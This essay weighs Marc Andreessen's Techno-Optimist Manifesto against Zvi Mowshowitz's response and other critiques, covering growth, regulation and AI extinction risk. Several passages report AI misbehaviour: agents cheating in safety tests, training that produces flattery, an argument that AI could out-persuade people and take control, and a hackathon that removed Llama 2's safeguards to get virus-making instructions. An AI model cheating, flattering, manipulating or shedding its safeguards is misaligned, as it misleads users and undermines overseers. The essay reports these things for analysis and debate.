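# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto

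## What does the Techno-Optimist Manifesto claim, and who is answering it?

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is an essay that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted on his investment firm's website on 16 October 2023. Andreessen uses "techno-optimism" to mean the belief that technology and free markets drive nearly all human improvement and that people ought to speed them up. He applies this belief to artificial intelligence without reservation, arguing that slowing AI down will cause deaths and calling those deaths a form of murder. He also lists "existential risk", the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future, among the names of a campaign against technology.

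Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, answered the manifesto in a short passage of a weekly post in October 2023. He agrees with much of Andreessen's case for technology in general but rejects extending it to AI.

### The two writers

Andreessen co-created the Mosaic web browser at the University of Illinois and co-founded Netscape, the early internet company built on it. As Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* notes, he is now best known as co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and for essays that the technology industry reads closely. He has money in AI. The a16z page for *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) lists announcements under his name of investments in two AI companies, Cognition and TypeSafe AI. These investments don't make his arguments wrong, but they are relevant, mainly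 because he makes his opponents' financial motives part of his own case.

Mowshowitz was a professional gambler and trader before he wrote about AI. During the pandemic he wrote weekly posts on COVID. In *Bet on it*, an interview on the Complex Systems podcast, he recalled that people were enthusiastic about the idea of replacing them with weekly AI posts, and that he agreed with some dread. The series had reached number 165 by April 2026. He also copies his posts to LessWrong, a web forum long interested in AI risk, under the name Zvi. He warns readers that he writes quickly and often corrects posts after publishing them. That matters here because his response to the manifesto is a few paragraphs in a weekly news digest. He had written at more length about how people argue over AI and progress in *The Dial of Progress*, published in June 2023.

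### From growth to accelerationism

The manifesto has fifteen short sections, most of them made up of one-sentence statements that begin with "We believe", though the statements do form an argument. Instead of footnotes, Andreessen ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" whose work he tells the reader to read.

Andreessen begins the Techno-Optimist Manifesto by arguing that everything good is "downstream of growth" and that a society that stops growing turns to infighting and finally collapses. He recognises only three sources of growth: population, natural resources and technology. Developed countries are losing population, he writes, and resource use runs into physical and political limits, so only technology can sustain growth forever. He then makes a much larger claim, that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology caused it. He supports this with examples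 that include the Green Revolution against starvation, electric light against darkness and vaccines against pandemics. These are all successes picked after the fact, so they make it plausible that technology usually solves such problems, but they don't show that it always can.

Andreessen holds that markets decide where the technology goes, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge of what people want and can supply is scattered among buyers and sellers, where no central planner can gather it. Prices carry that knowledge, and high prices attract entrepreneurs who then drive them down. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of the value it creates, while the other 98% goes to the rest of society. He also expects technology to raise wages, because it makes workers more productive and employers pay according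 to what a worker adds to output. He thinks a free market guarantees high employment at any level of technology, because even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others (David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage).

Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. In his account, falling prices leave people with money to spend, the spending creates demand for new products, and the cycle repeats at a higher level. The machine's two basic inputs are intelligence and energy, and he wants to place them in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He wants to raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand, using nuclear fission now and fusion later. He says physical goods would become as cheap as pencils and the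 world's population could pass 50 billion.

From this, Andreessen derives a policy of accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Its aim is to secure what the inventor Ray Kurzweil calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, by which each advance raises the rate of further advance. It is odd for a law to need deliberate support, but Andreessen believes that bad ideas "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission, which suggests he thinks opponents can stop this acceleration. Two of his patron saints, the pseudonymous accounts @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, belong to effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement whose members want companies to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible.

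### AI in the manifesto

Only a handful of the manifesto's sentences are about AI, but they are among the strongest in the text. Andreessen calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" and a "universal problem solver". He expects an "intelligence takeoff" that will raise human capabilities to "unimagined heights". He writes that AI can prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He therefore concludes that slowing AI down at all "will cost lives", and that deaths a suppressed AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

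Many critics of the manifesto could accept the factual part of that claim. If AI produces cures, then delaying AI delays those cures, and some people die waiting. But Andreessen doesn't adequately support calling those deaths murder. Murder ordinarily means killing someone on purpose, and a legislator who votes for a safety test doesn't intend anyone's death. Andreessen also doesn't count any deaths that AI itself might cause. If such deaths are possible, the same reasoning would make a murderer of whoever rushed the technology out, and settling the charge would require estimating the risk on both sides, which he doesn't do.

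Andreessen assures readers that people will stay in control of technology. He writes that the techno-capital machine "works for us", that "All the machines work for us", and that humans are, have been and "will always be the masters of technology". But he never argues that advanced AI will remain under human control, which is the point that people worried about existential risk dispute. He comes closest to the subject when he grants that machines take choices away from people by making decisions for them. He calls this "undoubtedly true", but replies that material abundance gives people more freedom than they lose.

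Andreessen also says he believes in neither utopia nor apocalypse. He sides with what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the Constrained Vision, which takes people as they are and tests ideas by experience. He adds that change only happens at the margin, which is hard to reconcile with an intelligence takeoff to unimagined heights.

### "The Enemy"

The section of the manifesto most relevant to people like Mowshowitz opens with the words "We have enemies." Andreessen says he means bad ideas, not bad people. He claims that a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology and life for sixty years, and he lists twelve of its names. Five concern caution about technology: "existential risk", "risk management", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" (the policing of harmful content and conduct on online platforms) and the "Precautionary Principle". The other seven, including "sustainability",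 "de-growth" and "stakeholder capitalism", come from environmental policy and business ethics.

These are very different things. De-growth is a programme for a smaller economy, and its supporters do oppose what Andreessen wants. Banks, airlines and venture capital firms practise risk management every day. "Existential risk" appears in the manifesto only here, in quotation marks and undefined, so a reader new to the term would not learn what its users fear or why.

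Andreessen goes on to discuss only one item on the list, the Precautionary Principle, which is the rule that society should hold back a new technology until someone has shown it to be safe. He writes that it would have prevented virtually all progress since the first use of fire. He says it was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, an effort he considers perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime, and he calls the principle "deeply immoral". This is his most substantial argument against caution. It is strong against anyone who wants proof of safety before any new technology goes ahead, but much weaker against someone who wants special care with one technology for stated reasons.

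The manifesto then gives a longer list of enemies, and few economists would object to much of it. The list includes stagnation, corruption, monopolies, cartels, regulatory capture (the bending of rules to serve the companies they are meant to restrain), bureaucracy, central planning, socialism and censorship. Andreessen therefore does not present himself as a simple defender of large companies.

Andreessen's assurance that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, becomes less convincing as the section goes on. He describes credentialed experts as "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable". He says people who hold the ideas he opposes are "captured" and suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for a festering resentment, and that their bitterness and rage lead them to mistaken values. He promises to help them out of their "labyrinth of pain". This offers an explanation of why people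 believe in existential risk but doesn't help readers judge whether they are right.

### What Andreessen had argued in June

Four months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen had tried to show that they were wrong. The essay is about 7,000 words long and entirely about AI. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that Andreessen told the technology writer Ben Thompson he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

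The essay begins with the benefits of AI, among them a patient tutor for every child and a collaborator for every scientist. Andreessen then attributes the widespread fear of AI to the moral panic that he says important new technologies have always set off. He sorts the advocates of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the two groups that favoured Prohibition in the 1920s. The Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, while the Bootleggers, chiefly the heads of large AI companies, stand to profit from rules that keep out start-ups and open-source developers. He expects the Bootleggers to win, as he thinks the big banks did after the financial crisis of 2008. But he concedes that attacking motives is not enough, and he goes on to address five feared harms.

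The first fear is that AI will kill everyone. Andreessen calls this a category error because evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. It "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", he writes, and it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He adds that the fear is unscientific because its proponents offer no testable hypothesis, nothing that would prove them wrong, and no way to tell when danger is near. He then returns to motives, writing that some of the worried are boasting about the importance of their own work, that others are paid to worry, and that "AI risk" has become a millenarian cult.

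He answers the remaining fears as follows.

| Feared harm | Andreessen's answer in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI ruins society through hate speech and misinformation | The greater danger is a small elite that censors what AI may say |
| AI takes all the jobs | There is no fixed amount of work; higher productivity lowers prices, which creates new demand and new jobs |
| AI causes crippling inequality | Owners of a technology profit most by selling it to everyone |
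| Bad people use AI to do bad things | True, but existing laws already cover the crimes, and defenders can use AI too |

He adds a risk of his own, that China wins the race for AI, and ranks it above the others. He therefore argues that large companies and start-ups should build AI as fast and aggressively as they can, that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers, and that governments should work with companies on AI for defence.

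Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis of extinction is reasonable, though he does not make it of his own forecasts. His argument that the fear of extinction is a category error is weaker, because it answers only the idea of a machine that comes to life and turns malicious. A system can do enormous damage without anyone, or anything, wanting it to. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen that February, made this objection in a reply to the essay, pointing out that the Chernobyl power plant melted down even though the engineers who built it did not want it to. Patel also wrote that AI is potentially more powerful than any human. A defender of Andreessen can reply that the essay promises only tools that augment human intelligence, which is a fair reading of its opening pages. Further on, however, Andreessen considers what would happen if machines replaced all existing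 human labour, and he predicts that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world".

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay page by page, found a similar shift. Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when he lists its benefits, but as only code when he turns to its dangers. Jacobs sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, so he had no stake in defending that fear, but he still concluded that Andreessen had called people names and left the question unanswered. That seems slightly too harsh, since Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals is an argument, though a brief one.

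The manifesto includes little of this. It keeps the economics of jobs and wages and the belief that machines serve their owners, but leaves out the category-error argument, the demand for a testable hypothesis and the admission that AI will help criminals and terrorists.

### Reception

Reactions to the manifesto were sharply divided. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said that Andreessen "jumps the shark" near the end, and Fortune (2023) called the manifesto a sequel that took the themes of his June essay to new extremes. James Pethokoukis, author of *The Conservative Futurist*, wrote in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto to disagree with.

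Andreessen does not appear to have changed his mind since writing the manifesto. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (2025), a podcast conversation with James Ellis, he still held that AI is best understood as code. In *Beyond P(doom)*, a June 2026 interview with Navin Girishankar, he argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress lie in regulation, policy choices and infrastructure.

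## What did Mowshowitz say about the manifesto and AI risk in October 2023?

Mowshowitz responded to the manifesto in *AI #35: Responsible Scaling Policies*, his weekly post of 26 October 2023. Responsible scaling policies are voluntary commitments by AI companies to take stricter safety measures as their models grow more powerful. The manifesto is a minor topic in the long post. He wrote roughly 250 words about it, mostly summarising *The techno-optimist's fallacy* (2023), an essay by the policy writer Matthew Yglesias. "If anyone requires a formal response", Mowshowitz writes, this essay is "the best we are going to get".

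Mowshowitz restated the essay's argument, reworked its main example and reproduced its last section, which is about AI. He praised that section for calling Andreessen out on "exactly the thing he definitely was doing". He then commented briefly on two other reactions, by Jemima Kelly and Mike Solana. He did not discuss the murder charge or the list of enemies. A week later he wrote one more sentence about the manifesto, in which he mentioned another critic, Zan Tafakri, and hoped that this would end the subject. He therefore endorsed someone else's rebuttal, and readers need both texts to see the argument.

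### Yglesias's argument and Mowshowitz's version

Yglesias's essay was out by 23 October, when the blog post *Tech Utopians and AI Doomers are two sides of the same coin* (2023) quoted its opening. Yglesias defines the techno-optimist's fallacy as going from the true observation that technology as a whole has enormously benefited humanity to the false conclusion that each particular technology is good. He had drafted the article several times earlier in the year and abandoned it because the inference seemed so plainly wrong that he suspected nobody believed it, but the manifesto persuaded him that somebody did.

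It is not quite clear that Andreessen does. He says technology can solve any material problem, including those created by technology, so he accepts that it creates some. The charge better fits his treatment of AI, where, as Yglesias complains, he skips the specifics and relies on general enthusiasm for technology and growth to justify a rush towards superintelligence.

Mowshowitz's summary turns the essay into an argument with five steps:

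1. Technology in general is hugely positive and important.
2. Some people deliberately held it back, which was very bad, and society should reverse what they did.
3. "Reversed stupidity is not intelligence": the opposite of a foolish view can be foolish too.
4. Some technologies are obvious exceptions to the first step, and these exceptions matter.
5. AI, the core subject of the manifesto, is one of them.

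Andreessen would accept the first two steps. Yglesias illustrates the second with nuclear power, which is also Andreessen's favourite example. Yglesias writes that activists in the 1970s pushed for so much regulation that nuclear plants became uneconomic, and that many of the activists' leaders opposed economic growth. He thinks that without these activists, every country could have cleaned up its electricity as much as France did.

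The saying in the third step comes from LessWrong, where the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it. Yglesias makes the same point when he warns against simply taking the opposite position to whatever the activists say. He argues that they greatly exaggerated the dangers of reactors and nuclear waste, but that flushing the waste down the toilet would still be very bad, and the best amount of nuclear regulation is still more than zero. This is a fair criticism of the manifesto, in which Andreessen goes from the failure of one movement against one technology to condemning caution in general.

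Mowshowitz is more definite than Yglesias and counts AI among the exceptions. Yglesias says he isn't qualified to judge whether AI companies are on the way to superintelligence. He argues only that recent progress is too great to dismiss the idea and that what the companies describe is obviously risky. He compares it to news that aliens with advanced technology will land tomorrow, which would both excite and frighten people, and he recalls that ships able to cross the ocean were not good news for the indigenous peoples of the Americas.

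Mowshowitz also exaggerates somewhat when he calls AI the manifesto's core subject, since only a handful of its sentences are about AI. Yglesias, like Mowshowitz, reads the manifesto as an attempt to sway the debate about AI risk, which is a reasonable guess about Andreessen's purpose given his June essay.

### The fentanyl example

Both writers use fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, as their example of a harmful technology, but in different ways. Yglesias focuses on its sale and use. He writes that its makers and distributors became much more productive over the previous ten years, and that this was bad. He thinks open dealing in a city centre is bad, and that sale in shops nationwide with big advertising campaigns would be worse. He expects techno-optimists to agree, since nearly all of them live in the Bay Area and dislike the open drug use in San Francisco. He concludes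 that even a field as beneficial as pharmaceuticals needs limits.

Mowshowitz moves the example from the sale of a drug to its discovery. He grants that people can reasonably think drug prohibition does more harm than good, but writes that even they would say someone who discovered fentanyl and decided not to publish had done a "mitzvah", a good deed. The example therefore doesn't depend on a view about policing, since a person can oppose jailing drug users and still wish that fewer people knew how to make fentanyl.

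The change also brings the example closer to AI, where much of the argument is about whether companies should build and release certain systems at all. In his next weekly post, Mowshowitz gave an even closer example. A hackathon at MIT had shown that, for about $200, people could strip the safeguards from Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download and modify. Users could then get instructions from the altered model for making the 1918 influenza virus. He conceded that experts could already find this information in published papers, but he worried that the model let many more people use it, and that the only way to prevent this was not to release such models.

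His stronger claim about fentanyl is easier to dispute. Hospitals use the drug for anaesthesia and severe pain, and a discoverer who kept quiet would have deprived those patients of it. Chemists first made it around 1960, and doctors used it for decades before the illegal supply grew. Anyone deciding whether to publish would have had to weigh an immediate medical benefit against an epidemic half a century away. This objection doesn't apply to Yglesias's version, because he asks only for tough controls on drugs that can also be very useful.

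### What would make AI an exception?

Fentanyl refutes the claim that every technology is good, because one counterexample is enough, but it provides no evidence about AI. To reach Mowshowitz's fifth step, a reader also has to believe that companies may soon build systems more capable than people, that humans could lose control of them, that this would go badly, and that nobody could undo it. Mowshowitz argues for these premises elsewhere, but not in the passage on the manifesto.

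He had put the first three together in *AI #8*, an earlier post in the weekly series. He wrote that AIs would not have to be far more powerful than humans to take control of the future, "merely more powerful". He reasoned that the future belongs to whatever is most intelligent and best at steering events towards its goals, that humans were about to lose that position, and that this would not end well for them. He then asked anyone who expected a different default outcome to explain why. In *AI #35* he reported, with evident approval, the historian Ian Morris's view that things smarter than humans will of course take over.

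This reasoning is hasty. Humans came to dominate other animals largely through intelligence, but companies design AI to serve people, and nobody designed humans to serve chimpanzees. Asking the other side to explain itself doesn't show that the design will fail.

*AI #35* gives a more concrete reason to think it might. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion before it became superhuman at everything else. Mowshowitz saw no barrier to this. He argued that an AI could match the most persuasive people in history, then improve by testing its messages on far more people than any human could reach. He added that developers train models to persuade even without trying to, because they reward answers that human raters like. In the same post, he discussed Anthropic research which found that such training produces flattery. If so, a system can learn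 to win people's approval without learning to serve their interests, and it can gain influence over them even if nobody built it to be hostile.

He brought up irreversibility while criticising a Google DeepMind paper on how to evaluate AI systems. Researchers can measure a harm statistically, he wrote, only if it is limited enough that they can tolerate it happening. If they misjudge a limited harm, the company can still withdraw the model, but nobody can do so after it has killed everyone or people have lost the power to switch it off. This irreversibility is the best reason in his October writing for treating AI differently from fentanyl, because governments can still change their drug policies after many people have died.

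In the next weekly post, Mowshowitz wrote that someone who doubts AI will transform the world soon should see it as like any other technology, a tool that people should mostly be free to build, use and profit from. His exception for AI therefore depends on the forecast that it will transform the world soon. Andreessen can't easily reject that forecast, because he predicts an "intelligence takeoff" himself, but he does reject the danger. Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, put one of Andreessen's lines in the headline: "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us". Lightning could never become more intelligent than the people who harnessed it, so the comparison assumes the point that Mowshowitz disputes.

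### The victims of delay

The most serious reply to Mowshowitz is that delay has victims and that people are bad at identifying harmful technologies in advance. The first point is Andreessen's murder charge without the word "murder". His premise, which Axios quoted, is that AI can save lives "if we let it". 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* makes the charge sound as if it covers every AI rule, but Andreessen's wording is narrower and refers to deaths that AI would have prevented if people had not suppressed it. To apply the charge to a particular law, someone would have to show which life-saving uses the law delayed and for how long.

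For some laws that number could be large. Economists have long made the same argument about drug approval, where patients die while a regulator reviews a medicine that turns out to work. These deaths are as real as those caused by a bad drug, though nobody can identify the patients. Mowshowitz accepts that caution has downsides. In *AI #35* he discussed a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the writer Daniel Privitera for achieving progress, safety and democracy together. He liked their measures but replied that everything is a trade-off and that getting some of all three would require sacrifices.

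The other half of the reply appears in a reader's comment under Yglesias's essay. The reader thinks techno-optimists believe it is a bad idea to let activists and officials, who mostly couldn't contribute to a technology themselves, decide which progress to allow, and don't really believe that all technology is good. That position involves no fallacy, and it can be right even if many technologies are as harmful as fentanyl. History also gives it some support. Everybody can now recognise the harm in Yglesias's examples, such as crack and cigarettes, but the technology that activists chose to oppose in the 1970s was nuclear power.

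Mowshowitz can answer that AI requires less foresight, because several companies openly say they are trying to build systems smarter than people. This only partly answers the objection, because opponents of nuclear power also thought the danger was obvious and the damage permanent.

In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economist Noah Smith (2023) endorses the manifesto but says that technology usually, but not always, improves most people's lives. He describes himself as an "active" optimist, who thinks progress will continue and do good only if societies choose the right policies. He also thinks technology needs several of the institutions that Andreessen calls enemies. Governments paid for much of the research behind nuclear power and the internet, a competent bureaucracy could approve projects faster than the courts do, and the laboratories of large monopolies produced the transistor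 and generative AI.

Smith nevertheless opposes scientists who refuse to build technologies such as nuclear weapons and AI. He argues that an invention gives society more choices, and that society then decides what to do with them. In his view, scientists who refuse assume they would decide better than society, which shows a lack of faith in it. He admits that societies can take a long time to learn. The printing press brought much conflict, and factory work became tolerable only after many years of labour law.

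This is a good reply to Mowshowitz's chemist, but it doesn't count against regulation. When an elected legislature slows a technology down, society is making the choice. Smith's argument also works only if society survives its first mistakes and is still in charge afterwards. He values technology because it gives humanity more control over its circumstances, so by his own standard an AI that took this control away would be a bad technology. In one of his examples, a small band learns to cook the seeds of its fruit trees, eats better for a while and then goes hungry as the trees die out. Smith's solution is to invent a way to cultivate new trees, which is possible only if somebody has kept some seeds.

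Rules can also shorten a delay. *A reply to Noah Smith* argues that self-driving car companies that lie to regulators about accidents create public distrust, which slows adoption. If penalties keep companies honest, people may accept the technology sooner. The time a company spends complying with a rule is therefore a poor measure of how many deaths the rule causes.

### A break-even calculation

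How much delay is worth accepting depends on numbers that neither man supplies. The following calculation is an illustration and is not Mowshowitz's. Suppose that AI would save 5 million lives a year, so that a one-year delay costs 5 million lives. Extinction would kill the roughly 8 billion people now alive. If the delay lowers the probability of extinction by an amount Δp, it saves 8 billion × Δp lives on average. The cost and the benefit are equal when

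Δp = 5 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.000625

This is 0.0625 percentage points, or one chance in 1,600. If a year's delay reduces the risk by more than that, it prevents more deaths on average than it causes.

That is a small number, which helps to explain why the murder charge makes little impression on people who take extinction seriously. But it is not so small that any worry justifies a delay. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the worried are right, meaning that AI carries a 10% risk of extinction and a year's delay would remove a tenth of that risk. If they are wrong, the reader thinks, the delay achieves nothing. The expected reduction in risk is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.05 percentage points, which is slightly too little to justify the delay, so this reader should narrowly oppose it.

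The calculation counts only people now alive. This favours Andreessen, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born. He hopes for a population of 50 billion, and counting that many lives lost would lower the break-even point to 0.01 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that delay lowers the risk, which is plausible if researchers use the year to learn how to control AI, but less so if careless developers use it to catch up.

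Andreessen would deny this second assumption. He had argued in June that the fear of extinction was a category error, which would mean that Δp is zero and any delay is a pure loss. He also considered a Chinese victory in the AI race the greatest risk, so he could say that an American delay makes the world more dangerous. The murder charge follows only if he is right to reject the assumption, and he doesn't argue against it in the manifesto.

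### Evidence from 2026

Newer evidence gives each side some support. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, reported a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. This is the kind of benefit Andreessen has in mind, although the figures measure detection, not deaths, and a 12% fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant. Mowshowitz also has no reason to delay a specialised tool like this, which doctors supervise. In support of Mowshowitz's concerns, the security start-up Gray Swan (December 2026) reported how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cheat, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*,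 a public record of its own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Andreessen's assurance that "All the machines work for us" is therefore untrue of some products already in use. But cheating on a task is far less serious than taking control of the future, and the wide gap between models suggests that developers can reduce it.

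## Does worrying about AI make someone an enemy of progress?

Mowshowitz fears AI but wants more houses, roads and power stations. Andreessen's manifesto lists existential risk and de-growth together as enemies, so its readers might expect anyone who fears AI to want a smaller economy too. In June 2023, four months before the manifesto, Mowshowitz published *The Dial of Progress*, which tried to explain why people like Andreessen treat him as an opponent. He was responding to an essay Andreessen had published that month and to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had criticised a public letter warning that AI could cause human extinction. *The Dial of Progress* contains Mowshowitz's fullest account of the thinking he believed was behind writing like the manifesto.

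### One dial for everything

Mowshowitz found both men's arguments "bizarrely poor", although he considered both highly intelligent and well-meaning. His theory was that they don't believe public debate can handle nuance. He suggested that they see society as having a single dial for all progress, which controls how much people can build and invent without asking permission or being stopped by officials and neighbours. In their view, anyone who warns about AI, however narrowly, helps to turn the dial down for housing and energy as well.

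Someone who believes this has a reason to defend every technology. Ideally, society would encourage progress almost everywhere and make a narrow exception for anything that might kill everyone. But a believer in the dial expects that politicians asked for that exception would instead write rules that protect established companies, restrict harmless uses of AI and leave the danger in place. Given that expectation, it makes sense to praise progress as loudly as possible without worrying much about whether each argument is sound.

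In an interview on the economics podcast EconTalk (2023), Mowshowitz described how restrictions might spread from one field to another. Once the state requires a licence to cut hair, people find it normal to require one for any job. Every new rule also strengthens the faction that wants more rules. He added that AI was one of the few fields where people could still move quickly, so a believer in the dial might think that restricting it would end the last hope for growth.

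He took the idea partly from an exchange about COVID. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson proposed deliberately infecting some young people under controlled conditions to reduce total harm. Cowen replied that governments could send the public only very blunt messages, so in practice the proposal would mean letting the virus spread. Mowshowitz agrees that the pandemic debate largely became a fight between doing more and doing less. But he points out that people who cared about the details won some arguments, and that policy on masks, surfaces and outdoor activities became more sensible over time.

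Mowshowitz agrees with the believers that the dial of progress "somewhat exists", and he writes that if he controlled it he would turn it up as far as practical, even though it also governs AI and turning it up might get everyone killed. He reasons that people in a prosperous society with something to hope for would make better decisions, including about AI. He also expects the extra freedom to do the most good in fields other than AI.

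Mowshowitz therefore disagrees with Andreessen largely about whether society faces such a crude choice. He would prefer two dials, one for AI capabilities and one for everything else. He wants to judge AI separately because progress can't help people if AI kills them. If people could turn the dial for everything else all the way up, he argues, they would feel less pressure to keep the AI dial high.

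A single dial for or against progress is too simple a description of public opinion. A reader of the essay objected that most people want governments to regulate superweapons and don't see this as opposing progress. That is a good counterexample, but fear of nuclear weapons may also have helped the campaign against nuclear power, and people who believe in the dial expect this kind of spillover.

The theory is also a weak account of what Andreessen and Cowen were thinking. Another reader thought it more likely that both had chosen their conclusions before examining the arguments. On EconTalk, Mowshowitz offered a more modest version that is easier to believe than a deliberate strategy of making bad arguments. He said that most economists who oppose AI regulation aren't being Machiavellian. They are applying a rule of thumb against regulation that has served them well almost everywhere else,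 and he would usually agree with them.

The theory also gave Mowshowitz a reason not to answer Andreessen's June essay point by point, which he thought would be useless if Andreessen's position didn't rest on those points. Here he came close to a fault he finds in Andreessen, since explaining why someone holds a view can't show that the view is wrong. Mowshowitz left the detailed rebuttal to Dwarkesh Patel and said that Andreessen responded by blocking Patel on Twitter almost immediately.

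### Cowen's demand for a model

Cowen rejected the theory, at least as it applied to him. Mowshowitz told EconTalk that Cowen "thinks that this is not what he is doing" and that the two planned to talk. Some evidence supports Cowen. Mowshowitz acknowledges that Cowen supported private technical work to reduce extinction risk, and a reader pointed out that Cowen makes careful distinctions when writing about immigration and the role of the state.

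Cowen complained that people worried about AI had no model. The podcast's host, Russ Roberts, paraphrased him as saying that they were willing to uproot the present way of life to prevent something they could neither specify nor test. Cowen contrasted this with climate science, in which researchers put many physical measurements into a simulation and get a range of possible outcomes.

Mowshowitz called this an isolated demand for rigour, meaning a standard that someone applies only to claims he dislikes. He argued that climate models rest on known physics, but nobody has equations for how people would deal with systems smarter than themselves. Sceptics also reject the argument at different steps, so he would have to build 40 different models to satisfy them all. He offered to model the danger under any assumptions Cowen supplied.

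That is a fair offer, but Cowen's demand is more reasonable than Mowshowitz allows. People who want to restrict a technology should say how likely they think each step towards disaster is, which doesn't require a physics simulation. Roberts said he found neither side's story convincing.

Mowshowitz asked for a similar effort from Cowen, who had suggested that AIs might have their own economy and that humans might be to AIs as dogs are to humans, with each training the other. Mowshowitz wanted Cowen to consider why people and dogs get along and whether those reasons would still apply to humans and AIs. In a weekly post that May, Mowshowitz had passed on Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer that people keep dogs only because they can't yet make something that suits them better.

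Cowen also offered tactical advice, asking why people worried about AI hadn't persuaded car dealers in Republican states to sign the statement on extinction if they wanted political influence. Mowshowitz dismissed this, saying nobody could have meant it as practical help. He may have been too quick to reject it, since legislators do listen to prominent business owners in their districts.

### Which of Andreessen's enemies are also Mowshowitz's?

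Andreessen may have put existential risk next to de-growth because he thinks all caution turns down the same dial. On that view, someone who wants safety tests for AI is on the same side as someone who wants a smaller economy, whatever they think of each other. But Mowshowitz shares many of Andreessen's other dislikes.

| On Andreessen's lists of enemies | Mowshowitz's view | Where he gives it |
|---|---|---|
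| De-growth | He would turn up the dial of progress as far as was practical | *The Dial of Progress* |
| Stagnation | Ever tighter rules could make society stagnate and decline | EconTalk |
| Bureaucracy | Job licences, huge environmental reports and dozens of veto points make people poorer | EconTalk |
| Regulatory capture | Governments are bad at writing rules that companies can't capture | EconTalk |
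| Monopolies and cartels | Regulation too often reduces competition when it should increase it | EconTalk |

He also shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for nuclear power. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a December 2023 post, he wrote that he and almost everyone else worried about existential risk from AI favour nuclear power more than 99% of people do. He surely exaggerates, but such people would be hard to fit into the sixty-year campaign against technology that Andreessen describes.

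Mowshowitz even has doubts about some of the work that Andreessen might call "tech ethics". In *AI #35* he criticised Google DeepMind's paper on evaluating AI for concentrating on harms such as discrimination while leaving out existential risk. He accepted that those harms were real but did not think they were the important ones.

Mowshowitz and Andreessen do disagree substantially about the Precautionary Principle. Mowshowitz rejects it for houses and nuclear reactors but comes close to adopting it for the most powerful AI. In May 2023 he wrote that if people don't want AI to take control of the future, they must prevent anyone from building sufficiently powerful systems until humanity is willing and able to keep control of them permanently. Andreessen could fairly call this a precautionary rule, though it covers only one technology.

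Competition creates a similar conflict. In the same post, Mowshowitz urged companies to stop releasing their models as open source. He argued that a race between three laboratories could still turn into cooperation, but that once anyone in the world could do the worst possible thing, someone would. He therefore wants few competitors in AI, although he wants many in most other markets. He regretted that people whose preference for decentralisation usually serves them well did not see that "this time is different". One reader replied that rent-seeking explained the alarm better, and that he couldn't see how central control would avoid a totalitarian nightmare. The risk of totalitarian control is a serious drawback of Mowshowitz's position, and a person can object to it without being careless about extinction.

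Mowshowitz had proposed a truce in *The Dial of Progress*. People worried about AI would campaign harder for housing, energy, immigration and science. In return, believers in the dial would turn their attention to those fields and stop discussing extinction in public if they were tired of the subject. He also suggested that companies might continue to move forward if they spent as much on safety as on making AI more capable, an idea he credited to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. By December he considered the offer rejected and wrote that the response was a further declaration of "internet war".

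### Kelly and Solana

Mowshowitz did not think all of the manifesto's critics deserved his support. He called the reply by Jemima Kelly, a columnist at the Financial Times, less essential than Yglesias's and "rather uncharitable". He was more sympathetic to Mike Solana, who runs the technology publication Pirate Wires and had mocked several of the critics. Mowshowitz agreed that those critics had written bad critiques, because they answered Andreessen's claim that technology was good by saying it was bad. But he complained that Solana didn't mention the good critiques.

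Solana had a point, because a critic who answers a case for growth by sneering at technology gives Andreessen evidence that the hostility he describes exists. Readers who see mostly that kind of criticism may reasonably conclude that the manifesto has made its critics defensive. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, makes a related case for accelerationism as an "overdue corrective" to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. But refuting weak opponents doesn't answer Yglesias.

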